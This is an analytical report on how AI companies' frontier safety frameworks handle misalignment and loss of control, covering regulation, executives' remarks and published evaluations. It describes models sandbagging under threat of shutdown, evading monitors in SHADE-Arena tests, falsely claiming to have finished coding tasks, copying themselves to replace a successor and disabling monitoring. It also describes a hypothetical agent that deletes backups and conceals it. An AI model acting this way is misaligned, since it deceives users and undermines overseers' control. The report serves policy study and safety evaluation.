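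Nvidia's risk assessment starts with the product. Simkin and colleagues give the example of object-recognition software, which is relatively low-risk when it monitors stock in a shop under human supervision and higher-risk when it identifies surgical instruments. Running it as a fully autonomous agent raises the risk further. Engineers can look for hazards in a repository that Nvidia compiled from sources such as consultations, market data and databases of past AI incidents.

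This method would handle the hospital's Larch quite well, because the medical setting and the lack of supervision would raise its score. It works poorly for risks that belong to no particular product or have not yet produced many incidents. Simkin and colleagues also call it "infeasible to map specific controls to risks" across all of Nvidia's models, so teams choose their own controls. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing solely on catastrophe.

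Nvidia's method explains why its framework has no fixed loss-of-control threshold, but not why its list of frontier hazards included discrimination and left out autonomy. The list may have seemed less pressing to a company that wasn't developing frontier models.

### What company leaders said

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when the company published its first framework, had for years publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. His views predate the framework, so they could have influenced its omission of misalignment risk. But he was a research leader, and his opinions don't prove what the people drafting the policy thought.

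In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower development, and others had to state their positions. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported a post in which Meta's chief executive argued that companies "have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned" because customers would not want misaligned agents. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* also quotes him as saying that alignment was becoming one of the capabilities that set models apart, and that companies risked "significant liability if their models cause harm".

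Zuckerberg argues that market pressure will discourage misalignment, without denying that models can be misaligned. This is reasonable for faults that customers can see. If Larch ignored instructions, the hospital would buy something else. But in the original example, Larch met its cost target and left a log showing a routine clean-up, so the hospital would have been satisfied until somebody needed the backups. Liability has a similar limit, because a court has to trace the damage to the model, and compensation is little use if the damage is catastrophic. Market pressure is weakest against concealed misbehaviour, which the misalignment provisions in other companies' frameworks mainly address.

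Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further, telling CBS News that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030, as Dina (2026) reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Weeks earlier, Huang had called apocalyptic predictions not grounded in science. Dina points out that this earlier claim was about evidence, whereas 0% is a probability. Huang also thought that the industry should go as fast as it can. At a conference that week, however, he said that a company should stop and get things right if it felt that a product, or the company itself, was out of control, according to Mint.

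Even if taken literally, Huang's claim that there is a 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 has little bearing on a framework. These documents cover far smaller harms, often thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they aren't limited to harms before 2030. Someone could agree with Huang and still want a loss-of-control threshold. Following the advice to stop when a product seems out of control requires one, since the company has to know what "out of control" looks like before it can stop.

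The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards* quotes an Amazon spokesperson, not the company's chief executive, as saying that models should be released "when they're ready and safe to use". The company also said there were risks if progress did not happen collectively, but it did not ask for a slowdown. The statement doesn't separate misuse from misalignment and, like Amazon's framework, it focuses on release and doesn't address internal use.

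These remarks are weak evidence of why companies originally omitted misalignment risk. They came more than a year after the first frameworks, in a debate about whether to slow down, not about what to test for. Zuckerberg made the case for market incentives five months after Meta added loss of control to its framework.

### Stated reasons as causes

A company's published reason may be sincere, but the company may also have come up with it after deciding to omit misalignment risk. Lawyers and communications staff tend to review these documents, and no company would want to write that it had nobody able to test its models for deception.

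Cohere's stated reason is the most believable as the actual cause of its omission. Cohere gave it at the time, it explains leaving out both weapons and autonomy, and it suits a company that sells to cautious businesses. Amazon's definition restates the omission without explaining it.

Meta's case is harder to judge. If its criteria had caused the omission, it should have changed the framework's scope only after its criteria or the facts changed. The criteria barely changed, but the facts may have, since Meta said in 2026 that it was focusing on outcomes for which it had "more mature, measurable threat models". Misalignment may have become easier to simulate between the two versions and then genuinely met the plausibility test. However, Google DeepMind was already recommending such simulations in the week that Meta published its first framework.

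In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the first framework, Meta also justified its focus on cyber, chemical and biological risks as a way to "protect national security while promoting innovation". This reason is compatible with the four criteria but doesn't depend on them. A company that started from national security would choose weapons and cyberattack without any criteria, and could have written the criteria afterwards to describe that choice.

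Few companies justified their exclusions, so Meta's failure to explain what it left out isn't strong evidence of bad faith. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gave both Meta and xAI 0% for justifying exclusions, although xAI did cover loss of control.

Meta probably has better evidence internally. It described workshops in which its staff and outside experts look for new catastrophic outcomes. Notes from those workshops might show whether participants discussed misalignment and rejected it or never brought it up.

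## What changed after regulators named loss of control

Microsoft and Meta left loss of control out of their frameworks when they could choose their own risk domains. In July 2025 the European Union published a code that named the risk, and in September California passed a law that did the same. Microsoft added loss of control in February 2026 and Meta in April. The order of events suggests that the rules caused the revisions, but the companies could have changed their minds for other reasons. Better evidence comes from the wording of the revisions and from companies that the rules did not apply to.

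### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, show by other means that they do.

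The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies following the code's safety and security chapter must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: CBRN threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In the wording that METR reproduces, signatories must also define measurable "risk tiers" for each risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A tier must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. A signatory that names loss of control without defining tiers for it has therefore met only part of the code's requirements.

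The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path". Nvidia, G42, Naver and Magic are not on the list either.

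Signing the code is weak evidence of good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came last. Mistral had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed its chapter on safety.

### California's law

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Fifty thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 23 days to perform that many. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

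A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
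- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The last of these can apply even if nobody misuses the model. A blackout that killed thousands after an AI system locked out its engineers would clearly qualify. The hospital's lost backups would qualify only if the missing records led to harm on the same scale.

The act separately requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but this might not cover the hospital case either. The category includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Larch deceived a user, the hospital, rather than its developer. The category also includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, so the developer might have to report the incident if a patient came to harm. That would depend on what counts as loss of control, which the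 act doesn't define. A federal bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), would drop the requirement that someone be hurt.

The act also makes it hard for a framework to deal only with misuse. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which can happen without any customer or outside attacker. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these internal risks.

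The act requires a company to describe its approach and follow it, but does not specify what the thresholds should be or what the company must do when a model reaches one. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. By comparison, a company with revenue of $100 billion could face a European fine of $3 billion.

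Some observers expected California's safety law to change little. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of CSET remarked that the companies it would apply to were "basically already doing these things". They were largely already publishing frameworks and testing models, but Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks still omitted loss of control that November.

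### Microsoft's revision of February 2026

Microsoft's revised framework tracks five capabilities instead of three, adding loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so that, once it is deployed, people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The last part of this definition closely follows the EU code's, including the word "reliably".

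An appendix has a full table of levels, from low to critical, for each of CBRN weapons, cyberoperations and advanced autonomy. Loss of control has a two-sentence paragraph. In it, Microsoft says it is "studying and progressing methods" for addressing the risk, and researching how to test models for it before deployment and how to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The entry for harmful manipulation repeats this text almost word for word, and adds that Microsoft bans customers from using its AI services to manipulate people.

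Without levels, testers can't give the rating that Microsoft's further reviews and safeguards depend on. If they discovered that Larch edits logs to hide its failures, they couldn't tell whether that was a medium or a critical problem. They could still invoke Microsoft's general promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, but that promise was already in the first version.

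The safeguards did not improve either. Microsoft's 2025 list included automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the one measure that might have caught a model working against its developers. The 2026 list omits it and describes monitoring as detecting "identified concerns", with abuse by users as the only example. Although Microsoft has added a risk that comes from the model itself, it still introduces the framework as a way to track capabilities that "could be misused".

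Microsoft's revised framework moves up from "proxy only" to "named without threshold". The public text lacks the measurable tiers that the EU code requires for loss of control, though Microsoft may have told regulators more than it published.

Microsoft was unusually open about the reason for the revision. In its change log, it describes a "one year update following finalization" of the EU code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on AI safety. It lists the two new capabilities first, then a new schedule for updates, "to align with regulatory obligations", and a new scope to match that of the regulations. The log does not explicitly attribute the new capabilities to the law, but their inclusion in this list strongly suggests that the law played a part.

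### Meta's revision of April 2026

Meta's version 2, dated 7 April 2026, goes much further. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could greatly affect the real world, and have no feasible way to recover that ability. This is narrower than Microsoft's definition because it excludes cases where people could eventually regain control.

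Meta also removed the assumption that had kept misalignment out of its first framework, where threat modelling meant working out how threat actors could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Meta now looks at how a model "could contribute" to a catastrophe, and includes threat actors in a threat scenario only "as relevant".

The framework lists two catastrophic outcomes for loss of control. One is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment. This could happen because AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them, or because a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. The other is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, either because the model disables or corrupts the monitors or because it learns to behave in ways they miss.

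Neither outcome is a catastrophe in itself, but Meta chose them because its research found that many routes to disaster involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms. A company that protects those mechanisms doesn't have to predict which disaster would follow. This approach suits the case in which Larch weakens the software that monitors its developer's models, because Meta would treat the weakened monitor as the harm to prevent rather than wait for a blackout.

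Meta's thresholds omit some of the best-known routes to losing control. Meta lists a model copying its own weights out of the company, acquiring money or computing power, and replicating itself as subjects for further research. It also lists the gradual loss of human oversight, in which people rely on AI for so long that they lose the skills to check it. Magic, a far smaller company, had already treated replication as a threat that called for strong safeguards.

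#### The two stages of testing

Meta first checks whether a model has the minimum abilities a scenario would require. For example, testers check whether it can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, change its performance on a safety test when prompted to, and pursue a second task alongside its assigned one without doing the assigned one noticeably worse. A model that can't do any of these things counts as moderate risk or lower and needs no specific safeguards.

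A model that passes any of the checks goes on to harder, more realistic tests. Testers ask whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, and whether it can recognise that it is being evaluated or monitored and get round this undetected. If they can't rule out that ability with reasonable confidence, Meta treats the model as having it. If a model does well enough in these tests to contribute substantially to a scenario, Meta does further threat modelling and writes safety cases to decide whether the risk is high or critical.

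Larch would probably reach the second stage, since it managed a hospital group's storage alone overnight. Leading models can now do tasks much longer than two hours, so almost any competitive model should pass through the two-hour check to the harder tests. The first stage is therefore cautious, but most of the protection depends on how well Meta carries out the second.

One of the second-stage tests is whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Meta's suggested sign is that, in several fields such as mathematics and science, a model masters new benchmarks within six months of their release. This has to happen with at least two of a field's latest benchmarks within 18 months. The measure is concrete, but it depends on how hard the benchmarks are. A model could master two easy new mathematics tests within weeks without any acceleration, and if researchers published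 only extremely hard tests, progress could double in speed without any model meeting the six-month limit.

#### Limits on dishonesty and misbehaviour

Meta also tests propensity, reasonably arguing that a model able to undermine control is not necessarily likely to do so. Its example limits apply once a model passes the check on software tasks or can carry out a malicious task unnoticed alongside a legitimate one. The model should then score at least 40% on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI also uses, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment.

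Meta's MASK limit is looser than xAI's. In a version with 1,000 questions, Meta's limit requires a score equivalent to 400 acceptable answers, so the other 600 could all be lies. A model that lied 550 times would pass under Meta's framework but fail under xAI's.

Meta doesn't describe the other test, but a limit of 50% presumably allows a model to misbehave in half of the trials. Suppose Larch had an independent 50% chance of misbehaving whenever doing so would help it meet a target. If the hospital put it in three such situations in one week, the chance of a week without misbehaviour would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. This calculation is pessimistic because such tests usually give a model a stronger incentive to misbehave than ordinary work does, but few hospitals would employ a person with that record.

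Meta calls the numbers illustrative and considers them alongside other evidence, so a model could pass both tests and still fail the overall assessment. For the same reason, Meta's reviewers might accept a model that narrowly failed one test. The limits still give outsiders something to check, as xAI's did.

Meta's planned safeguards are less developed than its tests. The company says it will focus on improving detection, writing safety cases before models become dangerous, ensuring models can still be monitored, and tracking how much automated research speeds up AI progress. Most of this is unfinished research. The framework still moves from "absent" to "named with threshold", because a model that reaches the high or critical level can proceed only with validated safeguards.

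#### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

In the same revision, Meta softened its measure for critical models, its most serious risk level, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". It also changed the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

The two frameworks may differ less in practice than in their labels. Under the first, Meta would stop development only if it could not mitigate the risk, while under the second, it will continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Under either, Meta would halt if no safeguard worked. But the new summary table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the standard in the main text, and Meta no longer has to announce a halt.

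Meta also made the levels easier to reach. Its main standard changed from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. If three rival models could already plan a cyberattack, a fourth would not uniquely enable it but could still contribute substantially. More models will therefore count as dangerous, which gives Meta a practical reason not to promise to stop each time.

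For loss of control, how long a critical model stays on hold depends on what Meta accepts as validation. A company can validate a filter against weapons questions by attacking it thousands of times. No comparable test can show that a capable model won't undermine its monitors, so a strict reading of "validation" would keep the model on hold for a long time. Meta's change log lists the new measures but gives no reason for them, although Meta promises in the same document to justify its updates.

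### The companies that still omit the risk

Amazon does not appear to have replaced its February 2025 framework, although it promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. The thresholds still cover CBRN weapons, cyber operations and automated AI R&D, the same three domains Amazon used to assess later Nova models. Amazon may be less of a frontier developer than it was. In July 2026, eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) advised customers not to plan around an "unconfirmed frontier-model release".

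Nvidia's latest framework appears to be the version that took effect in August 2025, a month after the EU published its code. The framework, by Simkin and colleagues, provides for regular reviews but does not list loss of control among its hazards. The most recent evidence on G42 and Cohere is METR's December 2025 comparison, which found that neither company's framework covered loss of control. Either company could have changed its framework since.

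As far as the published record goes, then, four of the original six still leave out misalignment and loss of control in December 2026.

| Company | EU code | SB 53 | Added loss of control? | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed | Named in its change log | February 2026 | Named without threshold |
| Meta | Refused | Uses the same computing limit | April 2026 | Named with threshold |
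| Amazon | Signed | Depends on how much computing it has used | No | Proxy only |
| Cohere | Signed | Probably too small | Not by December 2025 | Absent |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Says it is not developing frontier models | No | Absent (borderline) |
| G42 | Not on the list | No sign that it applies | Not by December 2025 | Absent |

Amazon and Cohere both signed the EU code, which lists loss of control as a risk that companies must always assess, but neither is known to have added it to its framework. This makes it harder to argue that the code changed companies' behaviour. Cohere may not need to add it, because the Commission says the safety chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. Amazon might have written a separate document for regulators, as OpenAI did. If it did not, its published framework falls short of the code.

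### How well the law explains the revisions

Fear of penalties under SB 53 explains the timing of Microsoft's revision better than Meta's. Microsoft revised its framework one month after the law took effect. Meta's change log lists no revisions between February 2025 and April 2026, so for the law's first three months its published framework still covered only weapons and cyberattack. Meta did not necessarily break the law, since it may not yet have trained a model large enough for the law to apply. But if Meta had been acting mainly out of fear of penalties, it would probably have revised its framework sooner.

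The choice of risks is more revealing, because the two rules have different lists.

| Risk | EU code | SB 53 | Microsoft, 2026 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Kept | Added for research only |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes, if the model acts without oversight | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Added | Added |
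| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | Added | Not added |

In 2025, Microsoft's framework lacked two of the EU's four risks, and those are the two it added. Meta refused to sign the EU code and did not add manipulation, which is on the EU's list but not on California's. Each company's additions match the rules it had accepted or could not avoid. Stronger models alone would not obviously explain why Microsoft added manipulation that spring and Meta did not. However, Meta may have had its own reasons to avoid the subject, since it runs some of the world's largest social networks.

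Meta had almost certainly read SB 53 when it wrote its framework, though the framework never mentions the act. The framework defines a frontier model partly by the act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's. Its section on whistleblowers refers to a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", and a passage on AI that controls machinery describes a system with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Both phrases appear in the act. Meta also promises to give the authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, as the act requires.

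These borrowings are mostly outside Meta's section on loss of control. That section does not use California's phrase about evading control, and its definition is closer to the EU's, even though Meta rejected the EU code. Its test for accelerating progress resembles one of Google DeepMind's, and both Meta and xAI use MASK. Meta may therefore have added the heading because of the law and then looked to competitors for the contents.

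Similar definitions are weak evidence in any case, because a small group of experts wrote many of the documents that companies draw on. Yoshua Bengio, for example, led the *International AI Safety Report* and was one of the chairs for the EU code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and Security Chapter*, title page). Meta could have picked up a phrase about losing the ability to direct or shut down a system from any of several sources.

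The comparison between companies also partly supports the legal explanation. Of the six that left misalignment out, the two that later added it show the clearest signs of preparing for SB 53. If two of the six had changed at random, the chance of it being this pair would be 1 in 15, or about 7%. This is suggestive, but the pattern could break down if Amazon has trained a model above the limit. SB 53 would then cover Amazon too, and one of the three covered companies would not have made the revision.

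A deeper problem is that California's law covers companies based on how much computing they use, so the companies it covers also have the strongest models. Both explanations therefore predict that the same companies will change. Telling the explanations apart would require a company that builds frontier models outside the reach of both rules. Chinese developers might qualify, since TechInformed found none among the early signatories of the EU code, but none of the twelve published frameworks comes from a Chinese company.

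Some companies clearly didn't need the law to make them name the risk. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Naver had all named misalignment or loss of control before the EU finished its code, and Naver is not on the Commission's list of signatories. The law also doesn't explain how much each company wrote. Meta included limits on lying and a two-stage assessment, neither of which SB 53 requires, while Microsoft wrote two sentences despite having signed the stricter European code.

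SB 53 may also have encouraged weaker promises. Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework faced only embarrassment. Now a large developer can be liable for failing to follow its framework, so its lawyers have good reason to replace "stop" with more flexible wording. Meta's new labels fit this explanation, as does an entry for loss of control that sets no threshold. But competition would also lead companies to weaken their promises, and the penalty is tiny for a company of Meta's size, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

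### Other causes in the same months

Models became more capable between the first frameworks and the revisions. Microsoft's framework covers capabilities that the company believes could emerge in the short to medium term. By moving loss of control onto the list, Microsoft implied that the risk could arise sooner than it had previously thought. It cited no test results or new evidence for this, and its change log mentions only the laws.

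Companies' plans also changed. By July 2026, eWeek was reporting that Microsoft was replacing outside AI models with its own technology, while Amazon was cutting back its range. A company that trains more powerful models has more reason to worry about controlling them. The report came five months after Microsoft revised its framework, but Microsoft's shift could still have influenced the revision, since such a change takes time to prepare.

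Meta's leadership changed in 2025. Alexandr Wang became chief AI officer, and Yann LeCun, who had dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, announced his departure that November. Meta's new framework gives the final decisions to the chief AI officer and to a "Director of Alignment and Risk", and its first sentence is about bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone. The new leaders may have taken loss of control more seriously. This would explain why Meta wrote so much more than the law required, which the legal explanation can't do. It would not explain Microsoft's changes, because no similar change of leadership is apparent there.

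Observed misbehaviour is the other obvious explanation for the revisions. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models reaching the internet from test environments and getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Most of these disclosures appear to have come after April 2026, too late to have caused either revision. Earlier laboratory evidence of deception could have influenced both revisions, but neither company cited any as a reason.

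The causes probably worked together. The laws gave each company a deadline and a list of subjects, which is enough to explain Microsoft's short entry. Meta's addition also required people who wanted to do more than comply, and threat models good enough to turn into tests. If California had not acted, Meta might still have added loss of control, perhaps later and without the sections on whistleblowers and internal use.

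### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nobody signed for Microsoft or Amazon.

The two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

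- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else.

Monitoring alignment during training would be a broader commitment than most companies had made in their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for instance, reviews misalignment risk only once a model reaches a certain level of stealth. Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". That would cover a model that breaks out of a test environment, but it would not obviously cover Larch, which misused its permitted access to the hospital's systems. Companies would have to rely on alignment monitoring for a case like that.

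The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord came months after both revisions, so it can't have caused them. It could matter more for companies that have yet to make similar revisions.

Of the four companies whose latest known frameworks omit loss of control, only Nvidia signed the accord. Its framework, in effect since August 2025, does not list misalignment among its hazards, but Huang has now endorsed monitoring alignment in frontier models. Nvidia could reply that the accord applies to companies that train such models, and Nvidia says it does not train them.

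## What companies tested and what incidents revealed

A framework records what a company has promised to test for, but the company may also test for risks that its framework leaves out. Amazon and Meta have both published detailed test results for their models. Amazon tested for some misaligned behaviour, which its framework doesn't cover, but under that framework no such findings could have stopped a release. Meta published extensive tests for loss of control three weeks after adding that risk to its framework. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during a test.

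### Amazon's Nova models

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of what was then Amazon's most capable model against the three thresholds in the company's framework. For CBRN weapons, an outside firm asked the model 120 biology questions and had experts score the answers. For cyberattacks, the model attempted 40 capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text.

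The tests for automated AI R&D came closest to addressing misalignment. Krishna and colleagues justified testing this domain partly by warning that if AI systems speed up their own development and are misaligned, the process could open the way to "covert sabotage", a danger the framework does not mention. At least some of Amazon's researchers had therefore connected automated research with misalignment within five months of the framework's publication.

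The main test in this domain was RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. In one, Nova Premier had to repair a language model that the testers deliberately damaged. It worked out the model's dimensions by trial and error, but the repair it submitted failed with an error, which is far below the performance needed to replace Amazon's researchers.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a research goal. Another AI model invented the scenarios, and a panel of AI judges looked for behaviour such as using tools unsafely or getting round safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier copies, compared with 17.4% for the earlier Nova Pro. They flagged behaviour in 56 of the 100 scenarios, compared with 33 for Nova Pro.

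Developers clearly don't intend models to get round safeguards, so Amazon did test for something like misalignment. The more capable model, Nova Premier, did worse. Krishna and colleagues suggested that this was because it attempts more complex interactions, which give the judges more to flag. They added that none of the behaviour crossed the framework's thresholds.

None of this behavior could have met the threshold, which depends on whether a model can fully automate frontier research. A model that got around every safeguard in every simulation would still fall below it if it was a poor researcher. The published totals also combine serious violations with clumsy tool use, so readers can't tell how worrying the 32.2% is.

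METR reviewed the logs and found no early signs of sabotage, strategic deception or reward hacking (earning a good score by cheating instead of doing the task). However, Amazon's safety filters were running during these trials and might have affected the results, so METR recommended repeating some of the trials with the filters off.

Six months later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covered the same three domains but reported no such repeat. It listed multi-agent stress tests among its methods without giving results, and described no search for deception or sabotage. METR agreed that the model was below the threshold for automated AI R&D, relying mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores from Amazon.

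Amazon also gave METR information that put an upper bound on how long it could have used the model internally before release. This matters for misalignment because the framework puts almost no limit on internal use. METR cited the information only as a reason to be more confident that Amazon had not severely underestimated the risk from automated research.

Nova 2.0 Lite was a good candidate for tests of unintended behaviour because a custom version of it powers Nova Act, Amazon's service for building agents that operate software for users. Such an agent could delete a hospital's backups even if it were bad at AI research.

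A study with nearly 800 participants found that Nova 2.0 Lite meaningfully helped people with the technical side of planning a radiological attack, a risk that Amazon's framework covers. The model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold, but Amazon still strengthened its filters and monitoring in response. It reported no comparable response to the behaviour that the judges had flagged in Nova Premier.

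Amazon may well have run other tests, since both reports were intended only to check the models against the framework. But the framework did not require tests for deception, and by January 2026 the published testing no longer included any.

### Meta's first tests for loss of control

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, devotes about 20 pages to loss of control. Muse Spark is the model behind the Meta AI chatbot. The tests correspond to the two catastrophic outcomes in Meta's framework, which are the failure of testing before deployment and the failure of monitoring afterwards.

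Meta first checked whether Muse Spark could speed up AI development so much that testing would fall behind. The model solved 42.9% of software tasks that take a person more than an hour, while Meta treats about 50% as a sign of the necessary skill. In machine-learning competitions, it scored well enough for a medal 15.8% of the time, below the comparable threshold of 60%.

The next tests examined sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When testers told Muse Spark to do badly on chemistry and biology questions, its score fell by about 32 percentage points while its general knowledge barely changed. An AI monitor reading its reasoning caught more than 90% of these cases. Testers then applied pressure without asking the model to underperform. In the strongest test, they told it that earlier versions had shown worrying expertise and no longer existed, and that it would be shut down if it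 was too capable. Its score fell by a small amount, nearly 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant on two of the six sets of questions.

Meta tested monitoring with SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a hidden one without a monitor noticing. Muse Spark succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, and in under 2% when the monitor could also read its reasoning. Meta considers a model effectively constrained if it succeeds in less than 60% of attempts. This threshold is very generous, because a model could complete its hidden task unnoticed more than half the time and still qualify. Meta says such thresholds inform its judgement but do not automatically determine a model's risk rating.

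In one test from another set, by Google DeepMind, the model acts as an email assistant, works out which messages the monitor checks, and tries to leak confidential information through the others. This closely resembles the hospital case, in which Larch worked out which log the hospital's monitoring software read. Muse Spark succeeded 62% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 25%. It did worse than people on the other three tests in the set, and Meta concluded that the model's capacity for covert action was limited.

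Meta published the results for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, in July, in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Test | What it measures | Meta's level | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, hard tasks | Software work that takes a person over an hour | Concern from about 50% | 42.9% | 57% (24 of 42 tasks solved at least once) |
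| SHADE-Arena, with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Completing an ordinary task and a hidden one unnoticed | Concern from 60% | Under 2% | 6.8% |
| Google DeepMind's stealth tests | Evading a monitor more often than people do | None stated | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful acts to reach a goal or avoid replacement | At most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |

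The April result on Agentic Misalignment was very close to the limit. This test has the model act as an agent and measures how often it does harm when harm would serve its goal or stop people from replacing it. Meta reported that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did harm, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 51.4% of the time and would have failed the test.

Meta published the limit three weeks before it published the score, so it may have known the score when it set the limit. There is no direct evidence of this, and Meta calls its limits illustrative. It also pointed out that Muse Spark could not act as an agent within Meta AI at the time, so the score had little bearing on that release.

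The honesty limit was much easier to meet. In Meta's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.1% on MASK, which met Meta's limit but might not meet xAI's stricter one.

### Results that no threshold covered

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, ran trials in which Muse Spark had a goal but no strong push to achieve it at all costs. Apollo found that the model misrepresented or concealed information 8% of the time on average. The rate reached 30% on impossible coding tasks, which the model falsely claimed to have finished.

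Muse Spark had a reward-hacking rate of 0% on Meta's own test, which also uses impossible coding tasks. The two tests measure different behaviour, because a model that doesn't cheat can still lie about having finished. But a hospital administrator who read only Meta's figure might assume that Muse Spark would report a failed backup.

Apollo also created a scenario in which Muse Spark found that its goal conflicted with the company's priorities and that a successor model would replace it. When Apollo strongly prompted it to achieve the goal, Muse Spark often copied itself to a new server and replaced the successor. In a similar scenario, it tried to switch off the monitoring system at what Meta called "significant rates".

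Meta published the self-copying result but did not use it directly in its risk assessment, because it considered the available test methods not robust enough. It also noted that the scenarios were artificial and lacked realistic monitoring. These objections are fair, since the testers had pushed the model hard and left it a way to copy itself. But because Meta's framework has no threshold for self-copying, a model could copy itself in most of Apollo's trials without reaching any published level. Amazon's simulations had the same problem.

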